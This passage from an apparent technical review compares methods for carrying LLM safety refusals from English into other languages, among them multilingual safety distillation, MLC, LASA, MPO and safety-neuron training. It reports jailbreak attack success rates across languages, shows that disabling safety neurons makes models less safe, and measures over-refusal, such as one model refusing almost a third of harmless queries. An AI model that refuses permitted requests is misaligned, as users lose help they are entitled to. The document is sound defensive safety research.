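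The paper doesn't give the same shares for the untrained model, so it's hard to see what training changed. Zhang and colleagues found that 87% of untrained Qwen3's Swahili answers were invalid, which allows a rough estimate. If that also held in the MSD tests, about 8% of the untrained model's answers were unsafe and 5% were safe. Training would then have barely changed the share of all answers that were unsafe (from about 8% to 6.67%), but it would have cut the unsafe share of valid answers from about 60% to 16%. The first share describes the current model's risk, while the second is a better guide to how the model will behave if it later learns to write Swahili properly.

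One of the paper's examples suggests a possible explanation. Untrained Qwen3 and the version trained with DPO both misread a Swahili question about sexual exploitation as one about paying for a wedding. After MSD, the model identified the subject in its English reasoning and noted that it was probably illegal, but its Swahili answer was incoherent. Qin and colleagues class this as safe reasoning with weak writing. This is only one example, and a user who gets such an answer still hasn't received a refusal.

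The choice of measure also explains some differences between papers. The MSD paper reports an ASR of 21.68% for untrained Qwen3-8B on MultiJail, while Zhang and colleagues report 5.7% for the same model and prompts because they count only unsafe answers, not invalid ones. For Llama 3, this difference in counting explains almost all of the gap. Zhang and colleagues found 12.5% unsafe and 10.2% invalid answers, or 22.7% together, close to the MSD paper's 21.21%.

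The treatment of invalid answers explains only part of the gap for Qwen3. In Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, the untrained model's ASR averages 10.3% in one paper and its unsafe rate is 2.7% in the other, yet the MSD paper describes invalid answers as negligible outside Swahili. The two teams may have generated the answers differently. For example, Qwen3 can write out its reasoning or skip it, and a length limit can cut an answer short. Percentages from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparing methods, even when the model and the benchmark are the same.

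Some results can't be interpreted unless unsafe and invalid answers are reported separately. For example, supervised fine-tuning raised Llama 2's attack success rate in Thai from 51.43% to 95.87%. The model may have become more dangerous, or it may have lost the ability to write Thai, and a developer would respond differently to each problem. The judge already sorts every answer into safe, unsafe and invalid, so publishing all three shares for each language, before and after training, would require no further judging.

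### Three model judges

GPT-4o judged all the answers in the main results. Its instructions define an answer as safe if it contains no unsafe content or refuses the unsafe query, and as unsafe if it contains unsafe content or responds directly to the query. These definitions overlap. If someone asks how to hurt a classmate and the model replies with advice on settling the quarrel, the answer contains nothing unsafe but arguably responds to the query, so judges can reasonably disagree about whether it is safe.

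Qin and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 judge the PKU-SafeRLHF answers again under the same definitions. The table gives the average ASR in percent for MSD and its closest rivals.

| Method | GPT-4o: Qwen3 | GPT-4o: Llama 3 | GPT-5.5: Qwen3 | GPT-5.5: Llama 3 | GLM-5.2: Qwen3 | GLM-5.2: Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.08 | 15.82 | 17.15 | 12.17 | 19.62 | 15.33 |
| MSD, on-policy | 7.62 | 1.78 | 4.21 | 1.67 | 4.50 | 2.20 |
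| MSD, off-policy | 6.54 | 1.22 | 4.81 | 1.15 | 3.90 | 3.00 |
| MPO | 9.08 | 4.38 | 5.28 | 2.38 | 5.91 | 4.65 |
| SDRRL | 9.12 | 7.70 | 4.61 | 3.10 | 4.60 | 6.10 |
| rDPO | 18.70 | 6.44 | 14.24 | 1.41 | 14.61 | 3.70 |

MSD made both models much safer according to all three judges, but whether it clearly beat the alternatives depends on the judge. On Qwen3, off-policy MSD led SDRRL by 2.6 points under GPT-4o but was slightly behind it under GPT-5.5. On Llama 3, rDPO scored better than on-policy MSD under GPT-5.5. One of the two versions of MSD always came first, but having two entries made that more likely. With 5,000 answers per model, a gap of less than about 0.8 points between rates near 4% or 5% is within the margin of error, so MSD and SDRRL are close to tied on Qwen3 under GPT-5.5.

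The judges also differed on many individual answers. Qin and colleagues merged unsafe and invalid into one category, then compared the three judges' labels on 280,000 answers from all four models and 14 methods. All three agreed on 85.4% and split two to one on 12.8%. The other 1.8% lacked one judge's label, and the researchers left 867 of these answers unlabelled because the remaining two judges disagreed. The judges therefore split more often than MSD's on-policy students failed on this benchmark, which was only 2% to 8% of the time. The paper doesn't recompute the ASRs from the majority labels, which would have been more useful than the agreement rates.

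A comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows that judges tend to differ on whether an answer is invalid or unsafe. On 3,150 answers from Llama 3, GPT-4o's share of invalid answers was 3.36 percentage points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's, and its share of unsafe answers was 1.93 points lower. A judge could reasonably give either label to an answer in broken Swahili that contains half a harmful instruction. This is an argument for keeping the ASR alongside the separate shares, because it doesn't depend on how a judge chooses between the two labels.

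### What the human check can confirm

Five human annotators also labelled each of 1,956 answers, 3% of those from the MSD students. The majority label matched GPT-4o's more than 97% of the time. The annotators agreed well with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The 97% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o labelled about 94% of the MSD students' answers safe, so someone who marked every answer safe without reading it would have matched GPT-4o about 94% of the time. A sample of this size should contain roughly 120 failures and could contain up to about 60 disagreements. It would be more informative to report, for each language, how many answers GPT-4o labelled safe but people called unsafe, and how many the reverse.

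Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators read English versions from Google Translate. Translation software can turn clumsy Javanese into smooth English, or a good refusal into nonsense, so this check is weakest on whether an answer is valid. The annotators also agreed least on that label (90.2%, compared with about 96% for the other two). Zhang and colleagues used fluent speakers for high-resource languages but also relied on translation for the low-resource ones.

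The sample covered only MSD's students, so it can't show whether GPT-4o judged the competing methods' students as accurately. A small developer could run a more useful check with one fluent speaker and 200 original answers in the target language. Half should come from the untrained model and half from the student, in random order and without labels. The speaker should see a larger share of the answers that the model judge rated unsafe or invalid, since these are rare.

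### Did the student lose other abilities?

Safety training should also preserve a model's general ability, and MSD did this well. After on-policy training, Llama 3's average on the MMMLU exam questions was almost unchanged, as were its scores in languages where it was weak, such as Swahili (36.43 before and 36.25 after). DPO lowered Llama 3's Swahili score to 17.38. Of the competing methods, only MPO preserved the average nearly as well as MSD.

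Qwen3's scores rose on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems translated into each language. This needs an explanation, because the distillation didn't teach it any maths.

| Language | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | MSD, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.6 | 92.8 | 84.0 |
| Chinese | 60.4 | 81.6 | 79.6 |
| Japanese | 59.2 | 76.4 | 70.4 |
| Telugu | 43.6 | 56.4 | 60.0 |
| Swahili | 31.2 | 23.2 | 41.2 |
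| Spanish | 84.4 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| German | 80.8 | 81.6 | 75.6 |

The untrained model probably wasn't much worse at maths in English than in Spanish. The English problems come from GSM8K, on which Zhang and colleagues measured 92.12% for the same untrained model when they asked it to solve each problem step by step and give only the final number as its answer. The most likely explanation for the score of 51.6 is that Qwen3 often solved the English problems but ran out of space or gave its answer in a form that the scoring software couldn't read. Training on either kind of safety answer apparently changed how the model finished its responses.

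English and Chinese supply about half of MSD's total gain on MGSM. On MMMLU, Qwen3's Chinese score rose from 58.27 to 73.32, but the untrained model had implausibly scored higher in Bengali than in Chinese. Without Chinese, the average MMMLU gain shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.2.

These results show no sign of serious damage, but they aren't evidence that MSD improves reasoning. The gains in Telugu and Swahili are perhaps more likely to be real, although the same fault could have affected them too. Reading 50 of the untrained model's wrong answers in English would probably settle the question, as would scoring both models again with a longer limit and a more forgiving way of extracting the number.

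An average can also hide a large loss in one language. Off-policy MSD lowered Qwen2.5's overall MGSM score by only 3.5 points, but its Thai score fell from 76.8 to 57.2. Llama 2's average MGSM score after on-policy training is published as 12.80, but its eleven language scores average 11.64, so someone seems to have divided the total by ten. The corrected average is still slightly better than the untrained model's 10.95, but it is no longer the best result for Llama 2. The averages for DPO, KTO, ORPO and MPO on that model contain the same error.

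### How close the student came to its teacher

If the student fails where the teacher succeeds, more or better training may help. If both fail, the developer has to improve the teacher first. A simple way to compare them is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

share of gap closed = (untrained ASR − student's ASR) / (untrained ASR − teacher's ASR)

For Qwen3 on MultiJail, this is (21.68 − 10.04) / (21.68 − 5.68), or about 73%. The table gives the results for on-policy MSD.

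| Model | MultiJail | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 106% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 85% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 110% | 115% |

Most students are already about as safe as their teachers on these tests, so they would have little left to copy if trained for longer. Qwen3 is the exception, and Swahili is again the main reason. Its teacher's average ASR over ten languages was 5.68%, so the teacher's Swahili ASR was at most 56.8%, even if every failure was in Swahili. The student's was 67.62%, so the teacher gave acceptable answers to Swahili queries more often. Perhaps the English context helped the teacher write Swahili, or perhaps it answered some queries in English and the judge accepted that. Counting the languages of the teacher's answers would show which, and is worth doing before attributing the gap to the training.

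A second measure, the divergence between student and teacher, fell in the unseen languages from 0.325 to 0.228 for Llama 3 and from 0.730 to 0.491 for Qwen3. Llama 3's final value was about the level at which the training languages had started (0.235). These drops support the idea that MSD changes something the languages share, but they could reflect either better judgement or a greater readiness to refuse.

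### The missing test for over-refusal

A student that refused every question in fluent Swahili would have an ASR of zero, so detecting over-refusal takes harmless queries as well.

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher might refuse too much and refer the reader to evaluations on benign queries further down. They later name benign-query refusal rates as part of the evidence for safe transfer. But the paper contains no such evaluations, and their web page for it has only the abstract, so whether MSD causes over-refusal is an open question.

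The capability scores show that the student doesn't refuse everything, since a model that did would score badly. But a model that refuses any question with an alarming word in it could still score well, because exam and maths questions rarely mention poison, knives or explosives. Such a model would wrongly refuse the harmless questions people ask about all three.

MSD may cause some over-refusal because all its training queries come from a safety benchmark, so the student sees few ordinary requests, and because the teacher's instruction tells it to look for harm first. In *PolicyAlign*, whose training resembles MSD's, the student refused more harmless XSTest requests than the untrained model did. But the effect isn't inevitable. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), which trains selected internal pathways instead, found refusal rates on XSTest and ordinary tasks close to those of the untrained model.

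### How to run a paired test

The most informative test pairs each harmful query with a harmless one that uses similar words. "How do I start someone else's car without the key?" could go with "How do I start my own car if the key's battery is flat?" A student that has learned to recognise harm, rather than react to particular words, will treat the two differently.

1. Write a few hundred pairs that cover the kinds of harm in the training set and some that it leaves out. Have native speakers write part of them in the target language. Many English look-alikes depend on a double meaning, as in "kill a computer process", and a translator may choose a different verb that removes the difficulty.
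2. Have a fluent speaker who hasn't seen the labels mark each query as harmful or harmless, and drop the pairs that cause disagreement.
3. Give all the queries to the untrained model, the teacher and the student, with the same settings.
4. Sort the answers to harmful queries into safe, unsafe and invalid. Sort the answers to harmless ones into full answers, partial answers, refusals and invalid answers. The second task needs new instructions for the judge, because under the instructions in the MSD paper a refusal of a harmless question counts as safe.
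5. Report the results for each language, including English, where over-refusal may also have increased.

The two refusal rates have to be read together. With invented numbers:

| Model | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | 4% | 56 points |
| Student A | 97% | 45% | 52 points |
| Student B | 92% | 7% | 85 points |

Student A has the better ASR, but it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests slightly less well than the untrained model. Student B is a real improvement over the untrained model. The difference between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless queries is what Aziz and colleagues call selectivity. A stricter measure counts the pairs in which the model refuses the harmful query and answers the harmless one, so a model that treats both the same way scores zero.

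The best way to judge whether a rise in over-refusal is more than chance is to look at the queries on which the two models differ. If, out of 200 harmless queries, the student refuses 14 that the untrained model answered and answers 4 that the untrained model refused, the refusal rate has risen by 5 points. If training had no effect, each of these 18 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. That split is therefore fairly good evidence of a real increase, while a split of 8 to 4 would be very weak evidence.

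### What harmless training queries could do

If the student refuses too much, the obvious remedy is to add harmless parallel queries to the training set. MSD suits this well because its teacher's instruction already covers safe queries, so the developer doesn't need answers or labels for them.

Harmless queries would have little effect on training until the student began to over-refuse. For example, suppose the reply to a harmless Swahili question about car keys can start with either "Kwanza" ("first") or "Samahani" ("sorry"), and the teacher gives these words probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. A student that still answers normally might give 0.9 and 0.1. The reverse KL divergence is then only 0.01, so training barely changes the student. A student that has begun to over-refuse might give 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is then 0.53, about 50 times larger, and training pushes the student back towards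 answering.

This fails if the teacher also refuses the harmless queries, because the student would then learn to refuse them too. The developer should first run the teacher on these queries and leave out the ones it refuses, or reword the instruction.

The right proportion of harmless queries is unknown, since Qin and colleagues didn't try this. *AfriGuard*'s equal split between harmful and harmless prompts is a reasonable starting point. Three short runs, with harmless queries making up none, a quarter and half of the training set, would show whether these queries reduce over-refusal and whether they make the student less safe. Some of the harmless queries should resemble harmful ones, because a student can learn to answer requests for recipes and still refuse every question about knives.

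### A checklist for accepting a result

A developer or reviewer can reasonably accept that a student has become safer in a language if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Did a fluent speaker check the test queries in that language, and are they free of translations or close variants of the training queries?
2. Does the evaluation give the safe, unsafe and invalid shares separately, for the untrained model as well as the student?
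3. Did the safe share rise and the unsafe share fall? If only the invalid share fell, the model has learned to write better, which is welcome but is a different result.
4. Are the answers in the user's language?
5. Do at least two judges from different companies agree on the improvement, and did a fluent speaker read some of the original answers, including ones the judges called safe?
6. Is the improvement larger than the margin of error for that language alone, and does it appear in more than one training run?
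7. Does the student answer harmless look-alike queries about as often as the untrained model did, in English as well as the target language?
8. Are the capability scores stable in each language, and does any large rise or fall remain after someone has checked the format of the answers?
9. If users might attack the model deliberately, does the improvement survive common jailbreaks?

MSD's result for Llama 3 in Swahili is good on both the size of the improvement and capability. Native speakers approved MultiJail's Swahili queries, and the judges agree that the model became safer overall. The paper does not settle the other items on the list for Swahili, including the separate shares, repeated runs and over-refusal. A developer who wants to deploy such a student would have to run those tests first, starting with over-refusal, because the published results contain no direct evidence about it.

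## Other ways to use parallel queries, and how to choose

Several other methods extend refusals from English to other languages. Most use translated queries, as MSD does, but they differ in the kinds of written answers they need and in what they change inside the model. All of them take more work than safety training in English alone, so a developer should first ask whether that would be enough.

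### When English training data are enough

Krasnodębska and colleagues built their RefusEU dataset to answer this for twelve European languages. Each example has a harmful prompt, a refusal and a harmful answer, all in the same language. Besides the 70B Llama model mentioned earlier, they retrained an 8B one that had also lost its ability to refuse, and compared more mixes of languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful test prompts that drew a harmful answer.

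| Training pairs | 8B: high-resource | 8B: lower-resource | 70B: high-resource | 70B: lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| All except English | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All twelve languages | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

English pairs alone restored most refusals in both models. The twelve-language mix had a clear advantage in the 70B model, but in the 8B model's lower-resource languages, English pairs worked better with a twelfth of the data. The paper states that the twelve-language mix gave the lowest rates for both models, but its figures show that the mix without English did best overall on the 8B model. The paper reports only one run per mix, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

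Training on English data helps much less in a language the model handles poorly. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), preference tuning Qwen2.5-7B in English raised the share of safe answers from 53.3% to 70.6% in Bengali, but only from 6.1% to 7.2% in Swahili.

Training only on English refusals can even make a model less safe. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, fine-tuned a small part of each of three models on English refusals and tested them in several languages. The average ASR on MultiJail fell from 31.47% to 10.98% in Llama 3.1 8B, but it rose from 19.86% to 21.72% in Qwen3-8B and from 10.93% to 23.49% in Gemma 2 9B. When they added translated queries and refusals, all three models became much safer than before training. The translations also made the training set several times larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the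 effect of language.

### Making translations look alike inside the model

Bu and colleagues keep ordinary safety training in English and add a second loss, called Multi-Lingual Consistency (MLC), which uses parallel queries. For each query, the method works as follows:

1. Run every translation through the model and take the activations at the last token, by default in the final layer.
2. Pass each list of activations through a small linear layer, which learns along with the model, and scale the result to length 1.
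3. Put the resulting vectors side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. These measure how strongly the vectors extend along each of several perpendicular directions.
4. Change the model so that the first singular value dominates, which happens when all the vectors lie along one line.

MLC loss = − log( exp(σ₁/τ) / Σ exp(σⱼ/τ) )

total loss = English safety loss + λ · MLC loss

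Here τ controls how sharply the loss favours the first direction, and λ sets the strength of the second term. For two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). With τ = 1, raising c from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the MLC loss from 0.60 to 0.30.

The English loss can use preference pairs. The developer then needs safe and unsafe answers in English, but only translated prompts in the other languages. Bu and colleagues used 2,835 English pairs and had GPT-4o translate the prompts into nine languages. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average share of safe answers was 59.6% before training, 66.4% after preference tuning in English, and 95.9% after the same tuning with MLC (92.8% in Swahili). In five languages absent from training, the average ASR on MultiJail fell from 8.06% to 0.51%.

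Qwen lost some general ability outside English when trained with MLC. Its average on a short multilingual exam fell from 55.2 to 52.7, although Gemma 2 9B's rose from 49.3 to 54.6. Applying the loss in a middle layer preserved more of Qwen's ability but made the model less safe. The last layers prepare words in a particular language, so making all languages alike there may interfere with this.

The formula could also cause over-refusal. It pulls translations of the same query together but has no term that keeps different queries apart. The training pairs all favour a safe answer over an unsafe one, so a model could satisfy both losses by treating every Swahili prompt like a harmful English one. The exam scores show that the model doesn't do this for every prompt, but the main tests don't measure how often it refuses harmless requests.

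*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (2026) attributes safety failures in low-resource languages to the model representing harmful and harmless prompts too similarly. Aligning only the harmful prompts wouldn't necessarily separate the two kinds, so a developer who uses MLC should probably add harmless parallel queries.

### Detecting harm in a shared layer

MLC tries to create a representation that all languages share. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, instead look for one that the model already has. Their method has three stages:

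1. Find the layer in which activations group most clearly by meaning and least by language. In Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 14 of 32, and in the other six models it was also somewhere near the middle.
2. Train a small classifier on that layer's activations to distinguish harmful queries from harmless ones, using English, Chinese and Korean.
3. Train the model to act on the classifier's result. If the classifier flags a query, the system inserts a warning before the answer that tells the model to refuse in the user's language.

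This resembles Aziz and colleagues' few-shot gate, which often flagged harmful queries that Qwen answered anyway. LASA addresses that failure by training the model to refuse when it gets the warning. The classifier has to stay in place after training, which makes the model more complicated to deploy.

Yang and colleagues trained on safe and unsafe answers in English, Chinese and Korean, but none in the low-resource languages. In Swahili, the ASR on MultiJail fell from 46% to 8% for Llama and from 56% to 13% for Qwen2.5-7B. Six other training methods, given the same three languages, left Qwen's Swahili ASR between 44% and 57%. Llama's average ASR over two benchmarks was 2.8% with the classifier on the chosen layer and 8.0% with it on the final layer.

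These rates are approximate. Almost all are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts per language, and with that many prompts a rate of 8% has a margin of error of about five points. GPT-4o judged the answers. Human reviewers found that 96.5% of its labels were right overall, but 4 of 20 were wrong in Swahili.

The classifier can detect harm only if the model represents it by the middle layers. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's general exam score in Swahili. The classifier also performed worse when the harm was implicit. On prompts that hinted at a harmful request through loosely related emojis, the ASR was 11% with LASA and 4% with ORPO, an ordinary preference method.

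Oppong and colleagues found very little of the English harmfulness signal in low-resource languages, at a layer close to the one LASA uses in Llama. This is limited evidence against LASA, because they present it as correlational and measured one direction taken from English. LASA's classifier learns from three languages and isn't limited to that direction. The Swahili results suggest that the classifier finds a usable signal, at least in prompts translated from English. Neither study shows whether the classifier would recognise harms that people express in a local way.

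### Matching the preference for safe answers

MPO, the preference method that Qin and colleagues compared with MSD, works on the model's probabilities for whole answers. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, define a reward gap for each query. With y⁺ for a safe answer, y⁻ for an unsafe one and |y| for an answer's length in tokens, the gap is

RG = log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − log π(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻|

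They measured it on 100 queries they had translated into five languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, which means that, per token, the safe answers were almost five times as probable as the unsafe ones in English and about equally probable in Swahili. Languages with larger gaps generally had lower ASRs.

Training brings the gap in the target language closer to the English gap for the same query:

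loss = ( β · RG_target − RG_English )² + ‖ h − h₀ ‖²

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the model, and β is a scaling factor. With β = 1, a Swahili gap of 0.05 and an English gap of 1.58 give a first term of 2.34. The second term keeps the model's activations on English queries, h, close to their original values, h₀. Removing this term made Llama slightly safer but worse at following instructions.

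MPO needs a safe and an unsafe answer in every language. Zhao and colleagues used only 100 examples per language, translated with Google Translate. MPO reduced Llama's average attack success rate on MultiJail across six languages from 31.91% to 5.98%, while the best of nine other training methods reduced it to 11.48%. MPO also did best with each of three translation models of different quality, probably because its target comes from the English answers, not the translations.

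The method's results depend heavily on the source language. When Zhao and colleagues used Arabic as the source instead of English, the average ASR fell only to 16.99%. It rose to 44.50% with Swahili and 58.20% with Bengali, so transferring from a language in which the model is unsafe can make it much less safe. English isn't always the safest source. Chinese worked better on Qwen2.5, although MSD did better with English on Qwen3.

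### Training only the parts that handle safety

A developer can also limit which weights change during training. Zhang and colleagues define a neuron as a single row or column of the model's attention matrices, which move information between tokens. They switch off each neuron and measure how much the model's output changes. A safety neuron is one whose effect ranks in the top 3% of its layer on jailbreak prompts but not on ordinary ones. A shared safety neuron meets this test in both English and another language.

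Switching off the shared neurons raised Qwen3-8B's average ASR outside English from 22.1% to 34.0% on MultiJail, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it only to 23.1%. Zhang and colleagues then trained all the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of each model's parameters, on 802 harmful queries paired with refusals, in English and in translation.

| Model | Before | Random neurons | English safety neurons |
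|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.93% | 5.12% | 1.59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.86% | 19.46% | 8.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.47% | 13.06% | 2.22% |

Choosing the right neurons made a large difference in every model. The gains also extended to unseen languages. Llama's ASR in Bengali fell from around 70% to between 12% and 16% on two benchmarks, even when Bengali was left out of training. Scores on exams and maths hardly changed.

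Some of the paper's comparisons are less reliable. Its LoRA results for Gemma and Llama are identical to the last digit on both benchmarks, which is probably a copying mistake. The figures for MPO and several other methods match those Zhao and colleagues had already published, so they don't come from the same experiment as the new results.

*Who Bridges Safety?* looks for pathways, which link safety neurons in neighbouring layers. Two neurons belong to a pathway if they tend to activate together on harmful prompts, or if changing the first clearly changes the second. Training updates less than 1% of the parameters. On Gemma 2 9B, the average MultiJail ASR over five languages fell from 12.32% to 2.29%. The paper lists 3.30% for the neuron method.

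Disabling the shared pathways raised Qwen3-8B's ASR outside English from 43.87% to 79.02%, which is strong causal evidence that they matter. Disabling all of a language's safety pathways, including the shared ones, raised it slightly less, to 77.36%. The pathways' effects therefore don't simply add up, which makes the evidence hard to interpret in detail.

Both methods need refusals in every language they cover, and someone has to repeat the search for neurons or pathways in each new model. But they leave most of the model unchanged, which suits a developer who needs to preserve its other abilities.

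### Templates as a source of queries

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) address how to obtain queries. A model often refuses to translate a harmful prompt, so they first replace the words that make it harmful with labelled slots, such as one for an illegal substance. A model then translates the harmless template and fills the slots in the target language. Harmful words in the slots produce an attack, harmless words produce a similar but innocent request, and the names of local groups, places or events produce a local version.

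They produced more than a million queries in 44 languages from 2,500 English prompts, and kept 500 of those prompts and everything derived from them for testing. A second test set covers 60 languages, so at least 16 of them are absent from the training data. They report that training on the templates made models more resistant to attacks and reduced over-refusal in multilingual tests.

Their tests of existing models show why both measurements matter. The table gives percentages for queries built from HarmBench.

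| Model | Harmful answers, original English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmful answers, localised | Refusals of harmless queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |

Olmo seems perfectly safe in English but isn't in other languages, while Llama does worst in English. GPT-OSS is very safe but refuses almost a third of the harmless queries. Using local names in the prompts raised the average rate of harmful answers for Apertus 8B but lowered it for the other three models, so localising a prompt doesn't always make it a harder test.

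The reported over-refusal rates are probably too high, a possibility Neuwinger and colleagues raise themselves. Native or fluent speakers who checked the labels agreed with 91% of the harmful ones but only 65% of the harmless ones. They often disagreed because a softened request still seemed harmful.

Templates could generate queries for MSD, including harmless ones that resemble harmful requests, which its published training set lacks. But the pipeline fills the template slots separately in each language, so a Swahili query and an English query from the same template may mention different items. To use these queries for distillation, a developer would have to fill the slots with the same items in both languages.

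### Comparing the methods

| Method | English answers | Target-language answers | Access to the model | Over-refusal in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | None | None | Weights and token probabilities | No |
| MLC (Bu and colleagues) | Safe and unsafe, with preference tuning | None | Weights and activations | No |
| LASA (Yang and colleagues) | Safe and unsafe, also in Chinese and Korean | None | Weights and activations, plus a classifier during use | No |
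| MPO (Zhao and colleagues) | Safe and unsafe | Safe and unsafe | Weights and activations | No |
| Safety neurons (Zhang and colleagues) | Refusals | Refusals | Weights and activations | Examples only |
| Safety pathways (*Who Bridges Safety?*) | Refusals | Refusals | Weights and activations | Yes |
| Templates (Neuwinger and colleagues) | Depends on the training method | Depends on the training method | None to create queries | Yes |
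| RefusEU preference tuning (Krasnodębska and colleagues) | Safe and unsafe | Optional | Weights, or a service that offers preference tuning | No |

The published ASRs can't be used to rank these methods. Even for Llama 3.1 8B before any of the methods is applied, the ASR on MultiJail's Bengali prompts is 39% in the LASA paper, 49.52% in the MPO paper and 65.71% in the safety-neuron paper. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is larger than many of the improvements the papers report.

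A method's score also depends on who tests it and how. Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with MPO and tested it in Swahili. On one benchmark, 4.44% of its answers were safe, while on MultiJail its ASR was 0.32%. Most of the answers were probably garbled, which only the first benchmark counts as a failure.

MSD has been compared directly with only some of these methods. It beat MPO in tests by Qin and colleagues, but they created MSD, and they trained MPO on different queries from those used in the MPO paper. No published study compares MSD with MLC, the method whose target-language data requirements are most similar to MSD's.

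### Which method to try first

The earlier tests of refusals and fluency in both languages show which of three situations a model is in. The advice for each situation is an inference from the studies above, since none of them tested a decision procedure.

If the model is safe in English and fluent in the target language, on-policy MSD is a good first choice because it needs no written answers in any language. If the developer already has English preference pairs, MLC is also worth trying, with the same translated queries and tests for both methods. Safety neurons or pathways are worth the extra work if MSD and MLC make the model safer but damage its other abilities. If the model is available only through a fine-tuning service, preference pairs in the target language are the practical option, and for a well-supported European language it makes sense to test English pairs first.

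If the model is safe in English but writes the target language badly, more safety training is unlikely to fix its main problem. The developer should first train it on ordinary text in that language and then measure safety again, since its harmful answers may become clearer too. Off-policy MSD is an option if the English context helps the teacher write clearly. In the meantime, a classifier like LASA's could trigger a fixed refusal written by a native speaker, so the model doesn't have to write its own. The classifier will work only if the model understands the language well enough, and it needs testing on harmless queries.

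If the model isn't safe in English, the developer should fix that first, because both MSD and MPO can pass on failures from the source language. Preference tuning on English pairs, with harmless queries included to limit over-refusal, is a reasonable start, and RefusEU shows that fewer than 3,000 harmful prompts can restore most refusals in English. MLC could improve English and the target language in the same training run, because it already includes an English safety loss. If the model fails only on certain kinds of harm, the developer can train on those in English and use MSD for the rest.
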